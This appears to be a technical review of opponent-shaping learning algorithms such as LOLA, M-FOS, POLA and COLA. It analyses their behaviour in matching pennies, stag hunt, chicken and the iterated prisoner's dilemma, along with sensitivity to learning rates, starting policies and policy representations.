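In a zero-sum game, the dropped term equals the shaping term. The dropped term is the product of ∂²V₁/∂p∂q and the opponent's gradient ∂V₂/∂q, and the shaping term is the same product with V₁ and V₂ swapped. Since V₂ = −V₁, the swap changes the sign of both factors and leaves the product unchanged. In matching pennies, each term equals −16x before multiplying by the learning rates, so a LookAhead agent makes the same updates as a LOLA agent under the 2017 formula.

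The identity between LOLA and LookAhead also holds for longer games and larger policies, as long as the game is zero-sum and the agents compute exact gradients. LOLA's near-perfect Nash play is therefore good evidence that accounting for the opponent's next step stabilises learning, but not that LOLA shaped its opponent, because LookAhead would have played the same way without trying to shape it. Demonstrating shaping requires a game in which LOLA and LookAhead can differ.

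A version of LOLA that keeps both terms has twice the damping and overshoots sooner. Willi and colleagues tested such versions in a single round of matching pennies, with policies in log-odds. At a look-ahead rate of 10, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, while COLA converged faster than it did at low rates. Willi and colleagues also proved that LOLA and SOS always diverge in a game with losses xy and −xy once the rate exceeds 1. Near 50/50, matching pennies in log-odds is the same game with payoffs a quarter as large, so the corresponding threshold is 4. A rate of 10 is well above the range in which LOLA could have settled at the equilibrium, so COLA's advantage there is that it tolerates large rates.

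### Exploiting a naive learner

Equilibrium play in matching pennies earns zero on average against any opponent, so a positive average return against a naive learner means that the agent has profited from the learner's mistakes. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS earned 0.20 per round against a naive learner and LOLA earned 0.02, which correspond to winning about 60% and 51% of rounds.

LOLA earned little because it stabilised the game. Once both players reach 50/50, neither can expect to win more than it loses. M-FOS instead kept the naive learner moving in a cycle and stayed one step ahead of it, so it earned more than LOLA but produced less stable play. LOLA also finished near the middle in matching pennies when Foerster and colleagues ran a tournament against older learning algorithms, which fits this explanation.

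The naive learner's own update shows where a lasting profit has to come from. After the step Δy = −4δx, player 1's payoff in the round just played can be written as

4xy = (old y² − new y²)/(2δ) + 8δx²

The first part adds up to at most 1/(8δ) over many updates, because y² always lies between 0 and 1/4. Its contribution to the average therefore shrinks towards zero as play goes on. The second part is never more than 2δ. In the single-round game, no strategy can therefore win more than about 2δ per round from a naive learner in the long run. This limit is close to zero for a slow learner, but a fast learner can lose more because it overshoots in ways that an opponent can anticipate.

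The experiments used repeated games and log-odds, so the exact bound does not carry over, but results from Lee and colleagues suggest a similar pattern. Their reproduction of M-FOS won 0.194 per round when the naive learner used the original learning rate. In their tournament, M-FOS won 0.47 from a naive learner with a learning rate ten times higher. The two tests differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole increase.

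M-FOS's score also depends on how it is trained. Lu and colleagues trained it with two optimisers and put the better result, 0.20, in their main comparison. The other optimiser, a genetic algorithm, reached 0.13. Lee and colleagues got 0.134 with the training rate printed in the M-FOS paper and 0.194 with the rate in the released code, which is ten times higher.

This is still the best evidence of shaping from the three games, because a fixed policy could not have produced a lasting gain. A naive learner that adapts fully to a fixed policy will at least break even against it, so to keep winning, an agent has to keep changing its policy in response to the learner or in anticipation of it. Winning this way is exploitation, and it does not show whether the same agent would cooperate in a game where both players could gain.

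### Stag hunt: reaching the better of two stable outcomes

In stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. With the payoffs that Lee and colleagues use, each gets 4 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts hare gets 3 and the one who hunts stag gets 0. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Both players do better if they both hunt stag, but stag is the better choice for a player only if they are confident enough that the other will hunt it too.

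With stag as the first action, a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, so k = 3. The general formula gives player 1's LOLA update as

−2 + 3q + 3η(1 + 3p)

A naive learner follows only the term −2 + 3q, so it moves towards stag if the other player hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. Two naive learners who start with the same probability of hunting stag therefore reach mutual stag only if that probability is above 2/3. The shaping term is always positive, because player 1 gains when the opponent hunts stag and, by hunting stag more often, gives the opponent more reason to do so.

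For two LOLA agents with equal starting probabilities, the boundary falls to (2 − 3η)/(3 + 9η), or about 0.44 at a look-ahead rate η of 0.1. If the players' starting probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly, 22% of starts lead to mutual stag for naive learners, compared with 62% for LOLA. Restoring the dropped term raises the boundary slightly, to 0.48 at the same rate.

Whether a pair reaches mutual stag also depends on whether both players use LOLA. If a LOLA agent with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 meets a naive learner and both start with the same probability of hunting stag, that probability must be above about 0.53 for them to reach mutual stag. From a start of one half, two LOLA agents would reach mutual stag, but the mixed pair would end up hunting hare.

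Published simulations show the same kind of shift. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compares ordinary policy gradients with Meta-MAPG, which also accounts for how its own and other players' policies will change as they learn. On a 21 × 21 grid of starting policies, 27.0% of starts led to mutual stag under ordinary policy gradients and 42.6% did under Meta-MAPG. The starts whose outcome changed lay near the boundary that separated the two outcomes under ordinary policy gradients. More than half of the grid still led to the worse outcome under Meta-MAPG, and an experiment that drew only starts far from the boundary would have found no difference between the methods.

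In mixed populations, LOLA can fail to produce cooperation unless a large majority of learners use it. With one set of stag hunt payoffs, the simulations in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* reached the cooperative outcome only when LOLA learners made up more than 86% of the population. More favourable payoffs lowered that threshold, eventually to zero.

### Why success in stag hunt is easy to overrate

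In stag hunt, a player who leaves mutual stag drops from 4 to 3, so mutual stag is stable without reciprocity. Two agents who always hunt stag are as stable as two who would punish a defection. A high return shows that the learners coordinated on the better equilibrium, but it does not show what they would do in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation needs reciprocity to be stable.

Results against naive learners need to be interpreted even more carefully. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS on stag hunt and had it play a naive learner. M-FOS averaged 3.93 and the learner 3.95, out of a maximum of 4. The original M-FOS paper has no stag hunt result for comparison.

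A much simpler player could reach the same outcome. Against someone who always hunts stag, the naive learner's update is −2 + 3 = 1, which is positive whatever probability the learner starts with. The learner will therefore come to hunt stag without any further influence. The fixed player earns 0 in early rounds when the learner hunts hare, but loses nothing once the learner has switched to stag. To credit M-FOS with shaping, an experimenter would have to show that it beat this fixed player, for example by getting the learner to hunt stag sooner.

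The opposite control pairs the agent with a partner who always hunts hare (q = 0), which makes the LOLA update −2 + 3η(1 + 3p). If the look-ahead rate η is above 1/6, an agent that already hunts stag keeps doing so and earns 0, although it would earn 2 by hunting hare. If η is above 2/3, the agent moves towards stag from every starting policy. This loss would not show up in self-play, just as the loss in the one-round prisoner's dilemma with k = 1 did not.

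### Chicken: the same term in the other direction

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Lee and colleagues' version, both get 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0. When neither player randomises, the only Nash equilibria are the two where one swerves and the other goes straight.

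With swerving as the first action, a = 3, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 0, so k = −2. Player 1's update is

1 − 2q − 4η(2 − p)

The shaping term is now always negative. Player 1 gains when the opponent swerves, and the opponent has more reason to swerve when player 1 is likely to go straight. LOLA therefore pushes player 1 to go straight so that the opponent will swerve. This fits Letcher and colleagues' description of LOLA agents in general as trying to enforce compliance by "accelerating forwards".

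The push succeeds against a naive learner. Once the LOLA agent's probability of swerving, p, falls below 1/2, the learner's update, 1 − 2p, becomes positive and the learner learns to swerve. LOLA then gets 4 and the learner gets 1.

Two LOLA agents make the same push. If both are certain to go straight, each one's update is 1 − 8η, where η is the look-ahead rate. When η is below 1/8, the update is positive and they back away from the crash. When η is above 1/8, it is negative, and runs end in a crash if they start near one or if the two players start with equal probabilities. Above 1/4, the update is negative at every pair of probabilities, so every run ends in a crash. Restoring the dropped term changes the two thresholds from 1/8 and 1/4 to 1/10 and 1/2.

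The crash in chicken is not a Nash equilibrium, since either player would gain by swerving. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* states that LOLA's resting points need not be equilibria of the underlying game, and chicken is a clear example.

Even a look-ahead rate too low to make the crash stable can reduce returns. While both players have the same probability of swerving, two naive learners approach a probability of 1/2 and earn 2 each. Two LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 approach 1/8 and earn about 0.6 each. Small differences between the players grow and eventually determine who swerves, but returns are lower until then.

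### The published results in chicken

Lu and colleagues used harsher payoffs: 0 each if both players swerve, −1 for the one who swerves and +1 for the other if only one does, and −100 each for a crash. M-FOS averaged 0.97 against a naive learner, which got −1.03. LOLA did almost as well, with 0.94 against −0.97. Lee and colleagues reproduced the M-FOS result with their own payoffs. M-FOS scored 3.94 to the naive learner's 0.99 and came out ahead in all five training runs. The winning scores are close to the most a player can get when the other always swerves.

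A fixed policy could also do this, as in stag hunt. A naive learner paired with a player who always goes straight has an update of 1 at every probability and soon learns to swerve. Lee and colleagues observed M-FOS going straight in their chicken tournament. The 3.94 shows that M-FOS found a winning commitment, but not that it adapted its policy to steer the learner. Nor does it show cooperation, since the learner ended with a third of what mutual swerving would have given it.

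The push can lead to crashes in self-play. Two LOLA agents in Lu and colleagues' experiment averaged −85.96, which means that they crashed in about 86% of rounds, because a crash gives each player −100 and every other outcome adds up to zero for the pair. A pair of naive learners and a pair of M-FOS agents each averaged approximately zero, so they almost never crashed.

In chicken, an average payoff near zero can mean either that both players swerved or that one always gave way to the other, because −1 and +1 cancel. Lee and colleagues' payoffs distinguish the two cases, since the average is 3 when both swerve and 2.5 when only one does. Two copies of DUOS, using an update rule trained only on the prisoner's dilemma, averaged 2.92 in this game, so mutual swerving is possible between learners.

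The advantage can also depend on which method commits first. When Lu and colleagues paired LOLA with M-FOS, LOLA scored 0.87 and M-FOS −0.94. From most random starting policies, LOLA needed only one update to go straight, while M-FOS had to start from a random policy and gave way. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

### Why some versions of LOLA crash

Willi and colleagues tested a single round of chicken with the same payoffs as Lu and colleagues. They report that at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, SOS and the usual form of LOLA crashed, while COLA and a form of LOLA that they call exact LOLA swerved.

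Willi and colleagues use "exact" differently from Foerster and colleagues. Foerster and colleagues' agents had exact gradients but approximated the effect of the opponent's step as linear. Willi and colleagues' exact LOLA instead evaluates the return after the opponent's full predicted step. They found that the two forms of LOLA behaved differently only in chicken.

A calculation suggests why. Suppose both players start at one half, and both the step size and the look-ahead rate are 0.5. A naive opponent's predicted step is then 6.1 in log-odds, which would take its probability of swerving from 0.5 to 0.998. The straight-line approximation instead takes it to about 2, which is impossible for a probability. The approximate update, with the dropped term restored, changes the agent's own log-odds by

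0.5 × 0.25 × (49 − 312.5) = −33

After that single update, the chance that the agent swerves is less than one in a trillion. Learning almost stops at such extreme log-odds, so both players remain in the crash. SOS can shrink its shaping term, but that wouldn't have been enough, because the same step would still be −13 with no shaping term. This crash results largely from huge payoffs, a large rate and a linear approximation, but the milder payoffs above show that the push towards it exists without them.

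The result also does not establish that COLA swerved because its update functions were consistent with each other. At the same rate, a version of LOLA with four levels of reasoning also swerved, although its measured gap from consistency was 4,320, compared with COLA's 0.03. Competitive gradient descent, which Willi and colleagues found to contain no shaping, swerved too.

The two papers' results also conflict. Lu and colleagues print the LOLA formula without the straight-line approximation. Agents using that form swerved in Willi and colleagues' experiments, but Lu and colleagues' LOLA agents crashed. Lu and colleagues used a repeated game, which makes the gradients larger, and the learning rates may have differed. Running LOLA with and without the approximation in both versions of the game would show which difference matters. Until someone does, the finding that LOLA crashes in chicken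 applies only to particular implementations and settings.

Repeated chicken can test reciprocity if the experimenter measures more than the average payoff. With Lee and colleagues' payoffs, a player who goes straight while their partner swerves gains 1. If the partner then responds by going straight with probability ρ, the player loses 2ρ in the next round. At a discount factor of 0.96, mutual swerving is therefore stable against a selfish player when ρ exceeds 0.52. The experimenter can estimate ρ by scripting the player to go straight once and then swerve again, and recording how often the partner responds by going straight.

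| Game and opponent | What success shows | What it leaves open | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, self-play | The learners settle instead of cycling | Whether shaping or mere prediction stabilised them; anything about cooperation | LookAhead agents, over a range of discounts and learning rates |
| Matching pennies, naive learner | The agent profits from the way the learner changes | Whether it can profit from slower or different learners | The agent's final policy held fixed; several learning rates for the opponent |
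| Stag hunt | The players reach the better equilibrium from more starting policies | Resistance to temptation; reciprocity | The same starts with zero look-ahead; a fixed stag player; a partner who always hunts hare |
| Chicken, self-play | The players avoid crashes | Whether both swerve or one always yields; how they answer a player who goes straight | Separate returns for each player; a partner who goes straight once |
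| Chicken, naive learner | The agent makes the learner give way | Whether it adapted or just committed; whether it crashes against its own copy | A player who always goes straight; self-play at the same learning rates |

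## Changing the starting policies and how they are represented

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has more than one stable outcome. Neither two constant defectors nor two tit-for-tat players have a reason to change. The outcome a pair of learners reaches depends on their starting policies, so a cooperation rate partly measures those policies. In one round of stag hunt, a boundary in the space of two probabilities separated the good starts from the bad ones. The boundary is harder to map for memory-one policies, which have five probabilities each.

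### How much the start can matter

The copying threshold worked out earlier gives part of the answer. Against a partner who responds only to the learner's last move, a naive learner's first update raises all five of its probabilities of cooperating if the partner's copying strength ρ is above 0.52, and lowers all five if ρ is below 0.52.

The partner's two response probabilities can be drawn at random in different ways. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, ρ exceeds 0.52 in 11% of draws. If their log-odds come from a standard normal distribution, ρ exceeds 0.52 in about 4% of draws. If both probabilities are close to one half, it never does. The game and the learning rule are the same in all three cases. These figures cover only the first update, since the partner is also learning, but they show how much the distribution of starting policies can favour or rule out cooperation.

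*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) maps such directions over the whole space of memory-one policies. It models populations in which everyone uses the same policy and drifts towards higher payoffs, which is mathematically the same as two identical naive learners taking very small steps. The game has no discounting, so the opening move doesn't matter and a policy is just four probabilities of cooperating. A grid with nine values for each probability gave 6,561 policies. All four probabilities rose at 1,424 of these policies and fell at 3,269, while at nearly all the others some rose and some fell. In this example, cooperating gave the other player ten times what the cooperator gave up. The standard payoffs, where that ratio is two, are less favourable to cooperation.

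LaPorte and colleagues also found that some cooperative policies are stable only against small changes. For example, suppose a player cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.4 after CD, 0.95 after DC and 0.9 after DD. Under their conditions, if two such players meet with the standard payoffs, neither gains by cooperating slightly less. But against a constant defector, this player would cooperate in 60% of rounds, giving the defector an average of −0.8, better than the −1 from mutual cooperation. An experimenter who checks only that learning has stopped would miss this, so experimenters should also test the final policies against a constant defector.

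### Sweeping the starting policies

Papers should report the starting distribution as probabilities of cooperation, because "random initialisation" can mean any of the three cases above. The next step is to choose the starting policies systematically. Testing a full grid is infeasible, because nine values for each of five probabilities give 59,049 policies for one player and about 3.5 billion pairs.

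An experimenter can sweep a two-dimensional slice of the starting policies. Both players open with cooperation half the time, then cooperate with probability x after the other player cooperates and with probability y after the other player defects. Trying 21 values of each takes 441 runs, which need little compute with exact gradients. The experimenter then colours each starting point by its outcome: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, one player exploiting the other, or no settled outcome. A second sweep with the look-ahead rate set to zero shows which starting points lead to cooperation without shaping.

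Exploitation cannot appear in this slice of the sweep, because two players with the same starting policy, the same learning rule and exact gradients stay identical throughout training. The sweep therefore needs a second set of runs in which the players start with different policies.

The share of runs that reach each outcome is a more useful summary than the mean cooperation rate. A mean of 50% could come from runs that split evenly between full cooperation and full defection, or from pairs that take turns cooperating in every run.

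### The same policies in new coordinates

Two experiments that start from the same probabilities can give different results if their programs store those probabilities differently. Zhao and colleagues tested this in the memory-one game with exact gradients, using 20 runs for each setting. Every run started close to random play. Naive learning never found tit-for-tat from there, although it could when it started close enough to tit-for-tat.

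They also varied the value of cooperation with a factor f. A player who cooperates loses 1 − f/2 and gives the other player f/2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. At f = 4/3, it is the standard game on a different scale.

In the simplest representation, called tabular, each of the five situations has its own log-odds of cooperating. After tuning, tabular LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run at every f above 1, though a method that succeeds only 86% of the time would still succeed in 20 out of 20 runs about 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that, near random play and with a large enough look-ahead rate, LOLA's update always points towards a policy of cooperating only if the opponent just cooperated. A large step in that direction leads to tit-for-tat. The perfect score therefore applies to starting policies near random play, and a sweep over starting policies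 would show how far from random play it holds.

They then applied a linear change of coordinates. One parameter still sets the log-odds of cooperating after CD, when the player has just been betrayed, but the program also subtracts twice that parameter from the log-odds in the other four situations. The change is invertible, so the same policies are available. LOLA still did not find tit-for-tat in any run. At f = 1.33, its agents ended up cooperating 96% of the time after being betrayed and never in any other situation.

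The arithmetic of a gradient step explains this odd policy. Suppose the gradient would lower the log-odds of cooperating by one unit in all five situations under the tabular representation. In the new coordinates, the same gradient lowers the log-odds by 15 in four of the situations but raises them by 7 after CD, so the player becomes more likely to cooperate when it has just cooperated and its opponent has defected.

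### Neural networks with the same behaviour

Nobody would choose those coordinates in practice, but a neural network also links its responses to different situations, because those responses depend on shared weights. The table gives the average probability of cooperation at the end of training for f = 1.33. "Outer POLA" is the version of POLA that Zhao and colleagues used when they could compute returns exactly.

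| Method and representation | Opening | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, tabular | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, tabular | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, new coordinates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Outer POLA, tabular | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, new coordinates | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
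| Outer POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

LOLA with networks cooperated on the first move only 15% of the time. Its average probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation also depended heavily on the payoffs: it was 0.03 at f = 1.1, 0.41 at f = 1.33 and 0.97 at f = 1.6. A researcher who tested only f = 1.6 would have concluded that networks cause little trouble.

The 0.41 is also an average, so the agents could have learned to reciprocate in a minority of runs. Zhao and colleagues also plot the share of runs that found tit-for-tat. They show each method at the settings that gave it the highest share, so LOLA's failures did not result from one badly chosen learning rate.

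The cause is clearest in the test mentioned earlier, in which one LOLA update gave very different policies to two networks that had behaved identically. In a toy example, a policy's log-odds are the product of two weights. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give log-odds of 1, but a small gradient step changes the log-odds in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second policy's log-odds therefore change about 50 times as fast. In a larger network, the direction of the change can differ as well as its speed. This dependence on the weights affects LOLA in two ways, because its shaping term also depends on the step it predicts for the opponent, and that step depends on the opponent's weights.

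### Penalising changes in behaviour

An ordinary gradient step trades off improving the return against staying close to the current parameters. POLA measures closeness by behaviour instead. Its agent looks for the policy that maximises its return after the opponent's predicted response, minus a penalty for how far its action probabilities have moved. The opponent's predicted response has the same kind of penalty. The weights affect this problem only through the behaviour they produce, so if the problem has a single best answer, two networks that behave alike before the update will also behave alike after it.

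The exact problem is usually too hard to solve, so the working versions approximate it. Outer POLA applies the penalty to the agent's own change but still predicts an ordinary gradient step for the opponent. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with two networks, outer POLA's policies were much more similar than LOLA's, though not identical. With networks at f = 1.33, outer POLA raised opening cooperation from 0.15 to 0.68 and cooperation after CC from 0.41 to 0.99. In the new coordinates, it kept most of its success, but its average opening cooperation at f = 1.1 was only 0.60.

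High cooperation did not always come with enough punishment to deter defection. At f = 1.1, outer POLA's networks cooperated 49% of the time after being betrayed and 94% of the time after defecting against a cooperator (DC). Against a partner with those average responses, a player who defects once gains 0.45 and then loses about 0.3 from reduced cooperation, so a selfish player would defect. At f = 1.33, the gain is about 0.34 and the loss about 0.41, so the punishment is enough to deter defection. Individual runs may differ from these averages.

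Zhao and colleagues also let agents condition on the entire history of play, using recurrent networks and returns estimated from sampled games. Over 10 runs, LOLA agents sometimes reciprocated but often learned to always defect, and none of the eight look-ahead rates tested did better. POLA agents reciprocated much more consistently and almost always cooperated with each other. The same pattern appeared in the coin game.

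An agent that has to estimate its opponent's policy also needs a way to represent that estimate. In another experiment, the agents' own policies were tabular and only the model of the opponent changed. LOLA reciprocated with a tabular or network model, but a linear change of coordinates in the model cut its opening cooperation to 8%, compared with 85% for POLA. Using a network therefore did much less harm when it represented the opponent's policy than when it represented LOLA's own. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the opponent's step, which usually points towards defection in every state, is easier to predict correctly than the agent's own step towards reciprocity is to get right.

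POLA has not outperformed LOLA in every setting. Lee and colleagues tested both with opponent modelling in a prisoner's dilemma, scoring self-play from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for the best. A tabular POLA scored 0.06 and LOLA scored 0.43. The payoffs were different, and the score covered all 50 matches, so a slow learner would have lost points even if it eventually cooperated.

### Changing the opponent's starting policy

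The experiments so far changed both players together. Testing whether an agent can influence different learners requires varying the opponent's starting policy separately. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) did this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using two copies of a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it. Their model-free method, ShapeLLM, learns from the rewards that follow its actions and, unlike LOLA, never differentiates through the opponent's update. Its results are therefore more useful as an example of how to run the test than as support for LOLA.

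In each trial, the shaping agent played five episodes of 20 rounds against a naive learner. The learner updated after every episode, while the shaping agent updated only at the end of the trial. The shaping agent's prompt included a running count of past outcomes in the trial, so it could detect changes in the learner's behaviour. After training, each pair played 100 games.

Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the learner's starting policy by renaming its actions. The model is more likely to choose some letters than others, so they searched all 325 pairs of capital letters for labels that gave starting probabilities near 75%, 50% and 25% for the first action (cooperating, swerving or heads). They then trained shaping agents against each learner with five seeds. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the shaping agent's first.

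| Learner's intended start | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Matching pennies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.99 / 0.01 | 3.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / −0.96 |
| 50% | 3.95 / 0.04 | 2.99 / 1.01 | 0.99 / −0.99 |
| 25% | 3.98 / 0.07 | 2.95 / 1.05 | 0.99 / −0.99 |

Garcia Segura and colleagues report that learners in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken ended up worse off if they started out more cooperative, but the effect is small. In this prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 0. The learner's payoff rose only from 0.01 to 0.07 when it started out less cooperative, with a 95% interval of ±0.07 on the higher figure. Both payoffs are close to 0 because the learner was cooperating while the shaping agent defected, which is nearly complete exploitation. The path to exploitation varied more than the outcome, since shaping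 agents cooperated for longer against learners that started out defecting.

They found no such sensitivity in matching pennies, although they had expected a learner near the 50/50 equilibrium to be harder to exploit. But their 50% learner was not very close to random play, since its probability of heads ranged from 32% to 66% depending on the last round. The equivalent learner in the prisoner's dilemma was further from 50%. It cooperated 38% of the time after mutual cooperation and 77% of the time after mutual defection, and its average over the five possible prompts was 66%. A single starting rate would hide these differences, so it is worth reading the full set of probabilities that Garcia Segura and colleagues print.

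Garcia Segura and colleagues trained new shaping agents for each of the three kinds of learner and changed some training settings, so the table also does not show one trained agent coping with all three. In the prisoner's dilemma, the limit on how far each update could move the policy was 0.2 for the most cooperative learner and 0.0001 for the least cooperative one. The results show that a successful shaping agent could be found for each starting policy, which is a weaker claim than robustness to an unknown starting policy.

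Their most instructive result comes from a control in chicken, where they gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within the episode to test whether extra information alone would help it. It averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but this apparent advantage came entirely from the starting policies. At the start of training, the better-informed player already went straight while the other swerved in 40% of rounds. When new labels for the opponent's actions reversed that imbalance, the better-informed player got 1.00 and its opponent 3.00 in every run. ShapeLLM still scored 2.99 against the opponent with the new labels.

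The shaping agent's starting policy also mattered. Listing the actions in reverse order in the prompt made both players choose the first action almost every time, so 99% of rounds initially ended in mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or mutual swerving in chicken. In some runs the policies then never changed, because the agents rarely tried the other action. Garcia Segura and colleagues added a temporary reward for varied play, and the shaping agent then averaged 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. It averaged 2.77 in chicken, because both players kept swerving in one of the five runs.

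## Changing the learning rates

Learning rates can change the outcome of a shaping experiment as much as starting policies do. In single-round chicken, raising the look-ahead rate from 0.1 to above 1/4 makes every pair of LOLA agents crash. A result at one tuned rate is therefore weak evidence about results at other rates.

### What each rate does

δ is the agent's own learning rate, η is the rate it assumes its opponent uses, and λ is the opponent's actual rate. LOLA's update uses only δ and η, but λ determines how much of the predicted response occurs after the update.

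The tandem game separates the three. Suppose the first rider uses LOLA with the dropped term restored and the second is naive. For small steps, their total force settles at

x + y = [λ + δ(1 − 2η)] / [λ + δ(1 − 4η)]

The total settles, but the first rider keeps pedalling harder and the second keeps easing off, each by 4λδη/[λ + δ(1 − 4η)] per update. With δ = η = 0.1, this change is 0.006 per update if λ is 0.01, 0.025 if λ is 0.1, and 0.036 if λ is 0.5. A LOLA agent gains less from an opponent who learns more slowly than the agent assumed, and nothing from one who doesn't learn at all, such as the stag hunt partner who always hunts hare.

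In self-play between identical copies, the opponent's real learning rate is the other copy's step size, so an experiment can vary at most two of the three rates independently. If one number sets all three, as in Willi and colleagues' experiments, doubling it doubles the naive part of the update, quadruples the shaping part, and also makes the opponent learn faster.

Zhao and colleagues' pseudocode for outer POLA takes a step size, an assumed opponent learning rate and a penalty strength. If the inner loop runs until it converges, the step size affects only how quickly it converges, and the penalty strength determines how far the policy moves. A test that varies POLA's own learning rate should therefore vary the penalty strength.

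### Too little look-ahead and too much

As η approaches zero, the shaping term disappears and LOLA becomes a naive learner. How large η must be for LOLA to encourage cooperation depends on the game and on how the return is scaled. One example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, a discount factor of 0.96, policies in log-odds, and two players who start at exactly random play. If the learning rates apply to the discounted return, the naive part of the first update lowers the log-odds of cooperating by 1.5δ in each of the four situations after the opening. The shaping part adds 4.35δη where the opponent has just cooperated and subtracts the same amount where it has just defected. LOLA therefore starts to reward the opponent's cooperation only if η is above 0.34, or about 0.28 with the dropped term restored. If the rates apply to the normalised return, both thresholds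 are 25 times higher.

The calculation is consistent with what Willi and colleagues found at the two learning rates they tried in this game. At 0.03, every method they compared ended in mutual defection. At 1.0, LOLA and SOS found tit-for-tat, and COLA earned close to the best joint payoff. They tested no rates in between, so the point where defection gives way to cooperation comes only from the calculation. Their runs also started from more varied policies.

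A large η causes two problems. First, it breaks the assumption that the opponent's step is small, which Foerster and colleagues used to derive their update. This is how a predicted probability in chicken could reach 2. Second, the shaping term can overwhelm the naive part even when the predictions are valid. Two LOLA riders on the tandem settle at a total of (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η), which grows without limit as η approaches 1/4. Above 1/4 they never settle. Reducing δ doesn't prevent this, because δ isn't in the formula and only changes how fast the total diverges.

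### Measuring whether two agents predict each other correctly

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so its prediction is wrong in self-play even at a moderate learning rate. An obvious fix is to add levels, so that second-order LOLA assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, third-order LOLA assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. Willi and colleagues asked whether this process converges to two updates that are each the right response to the other. Their consistency loss measures the remaining gap as the squared difference between each player's update and the right response to the other player's actual update, averaged over many sampled pairs of policies.

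In the tandem game, the loss is the sum of the squared differences between what each rider adds and the right response to what the other adds. Suppose the learning rate is 1.0 and the total force is currently 0. A naive rider would add 2. A LOLA rider, expecting a naive partner, adds 6. The right response to a partner who adds 6 is to add 14, so each LOLA rider misses by 8, which gives the published loss of 8² + 8² = 128. Sixth-order LOLA adds 254 when it should add 510, so each rider misses by 256 and the loss rises to 131,072.

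At a rate of 0.1, extra levels help. The loss falls from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 for sixth-order LOLA. Working through the recursion shows that the levels close in on an answer only if the rate is below 3/8. The published figures agree, with a clear improvement at 0.3 and almost none at 0.5, where the loss goes from 12.81 to 12.35. (The figure printed for third-order LOLA at a rate of 1.0 is 512, but the recursion gives 2,048. The printed value belongs to second-order LOLA.)

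COLA trains two small neural networks to minimise the consistency loss, without computing successive orders of LOLA. Willi and colleagues ran this comparison in seven games. They took higher-order LOLA up to the sixth order in the tandem, Hamiltonian and Balduzzi games and up to the fourth in the other four. The Hamiltonian game has losses xy and −xy, which produce a cycle, and the Balduzzi game adds a weak pull towards zero to a much stronger version of that cycle. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10 and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

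| Game | Rates tested | Extra levels help at | Extra levels stop helping at | Loss at top rate, highest order | Loss at top rate, COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 131,072 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Matching pennies | 0.01 to 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 6.56 | 0.002 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.03 and 1.0 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 381 | 1.06 |
| Hamiltonian | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13.7 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
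| Balduzzi | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Ultimatum | 0.001 to 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| Chicken | 0.01 to 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 46,637 | 0.01 |

The losses are not comparable between games because they grow with the payoffs, and a crash in this version of chicken carries a loss of 100. The look-ahead rates at which extra levels stop helping are more informative. They differ by a factor of about a hundred between chicken and matching pennies, so a rate can only be called high relative to a particular game. The recursion implies that extra levels should help up to a rate of 0.071 in the Balduzzi game, which matches the table. For the Hamiltonian game it implies a limit of 0.71, which does not match, so that row is worth rerunning.

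COLA has low losses and also converges over a wider range of learning rates. In the tandem game at a learning rate of 1.0, LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA all diverged, while COLA converged. For the Hamiltonian game, Willi and colleagues proved that the only consistent pair of linear updates converges at every positive learning rate, and faster at higher ones. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the fixed point by 0.97 at a rate of 0.1 and by 0.22 at 1.0.

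### Settling on a worse outcome

This does not mean that COLA's players end up better off. The table shows where players settle in the tandem game, as implied by the formulas in Willi and colleagues' paper. LOLA here uses the linear approximation and keeps both terms. For comparison, naive riders settle at a total of 1, with a joint loss of 0.

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA: total force | LOLA: joint loss | Consistent updates: total force | Consistent updates: joint loss |
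|---|---|---|---|---|
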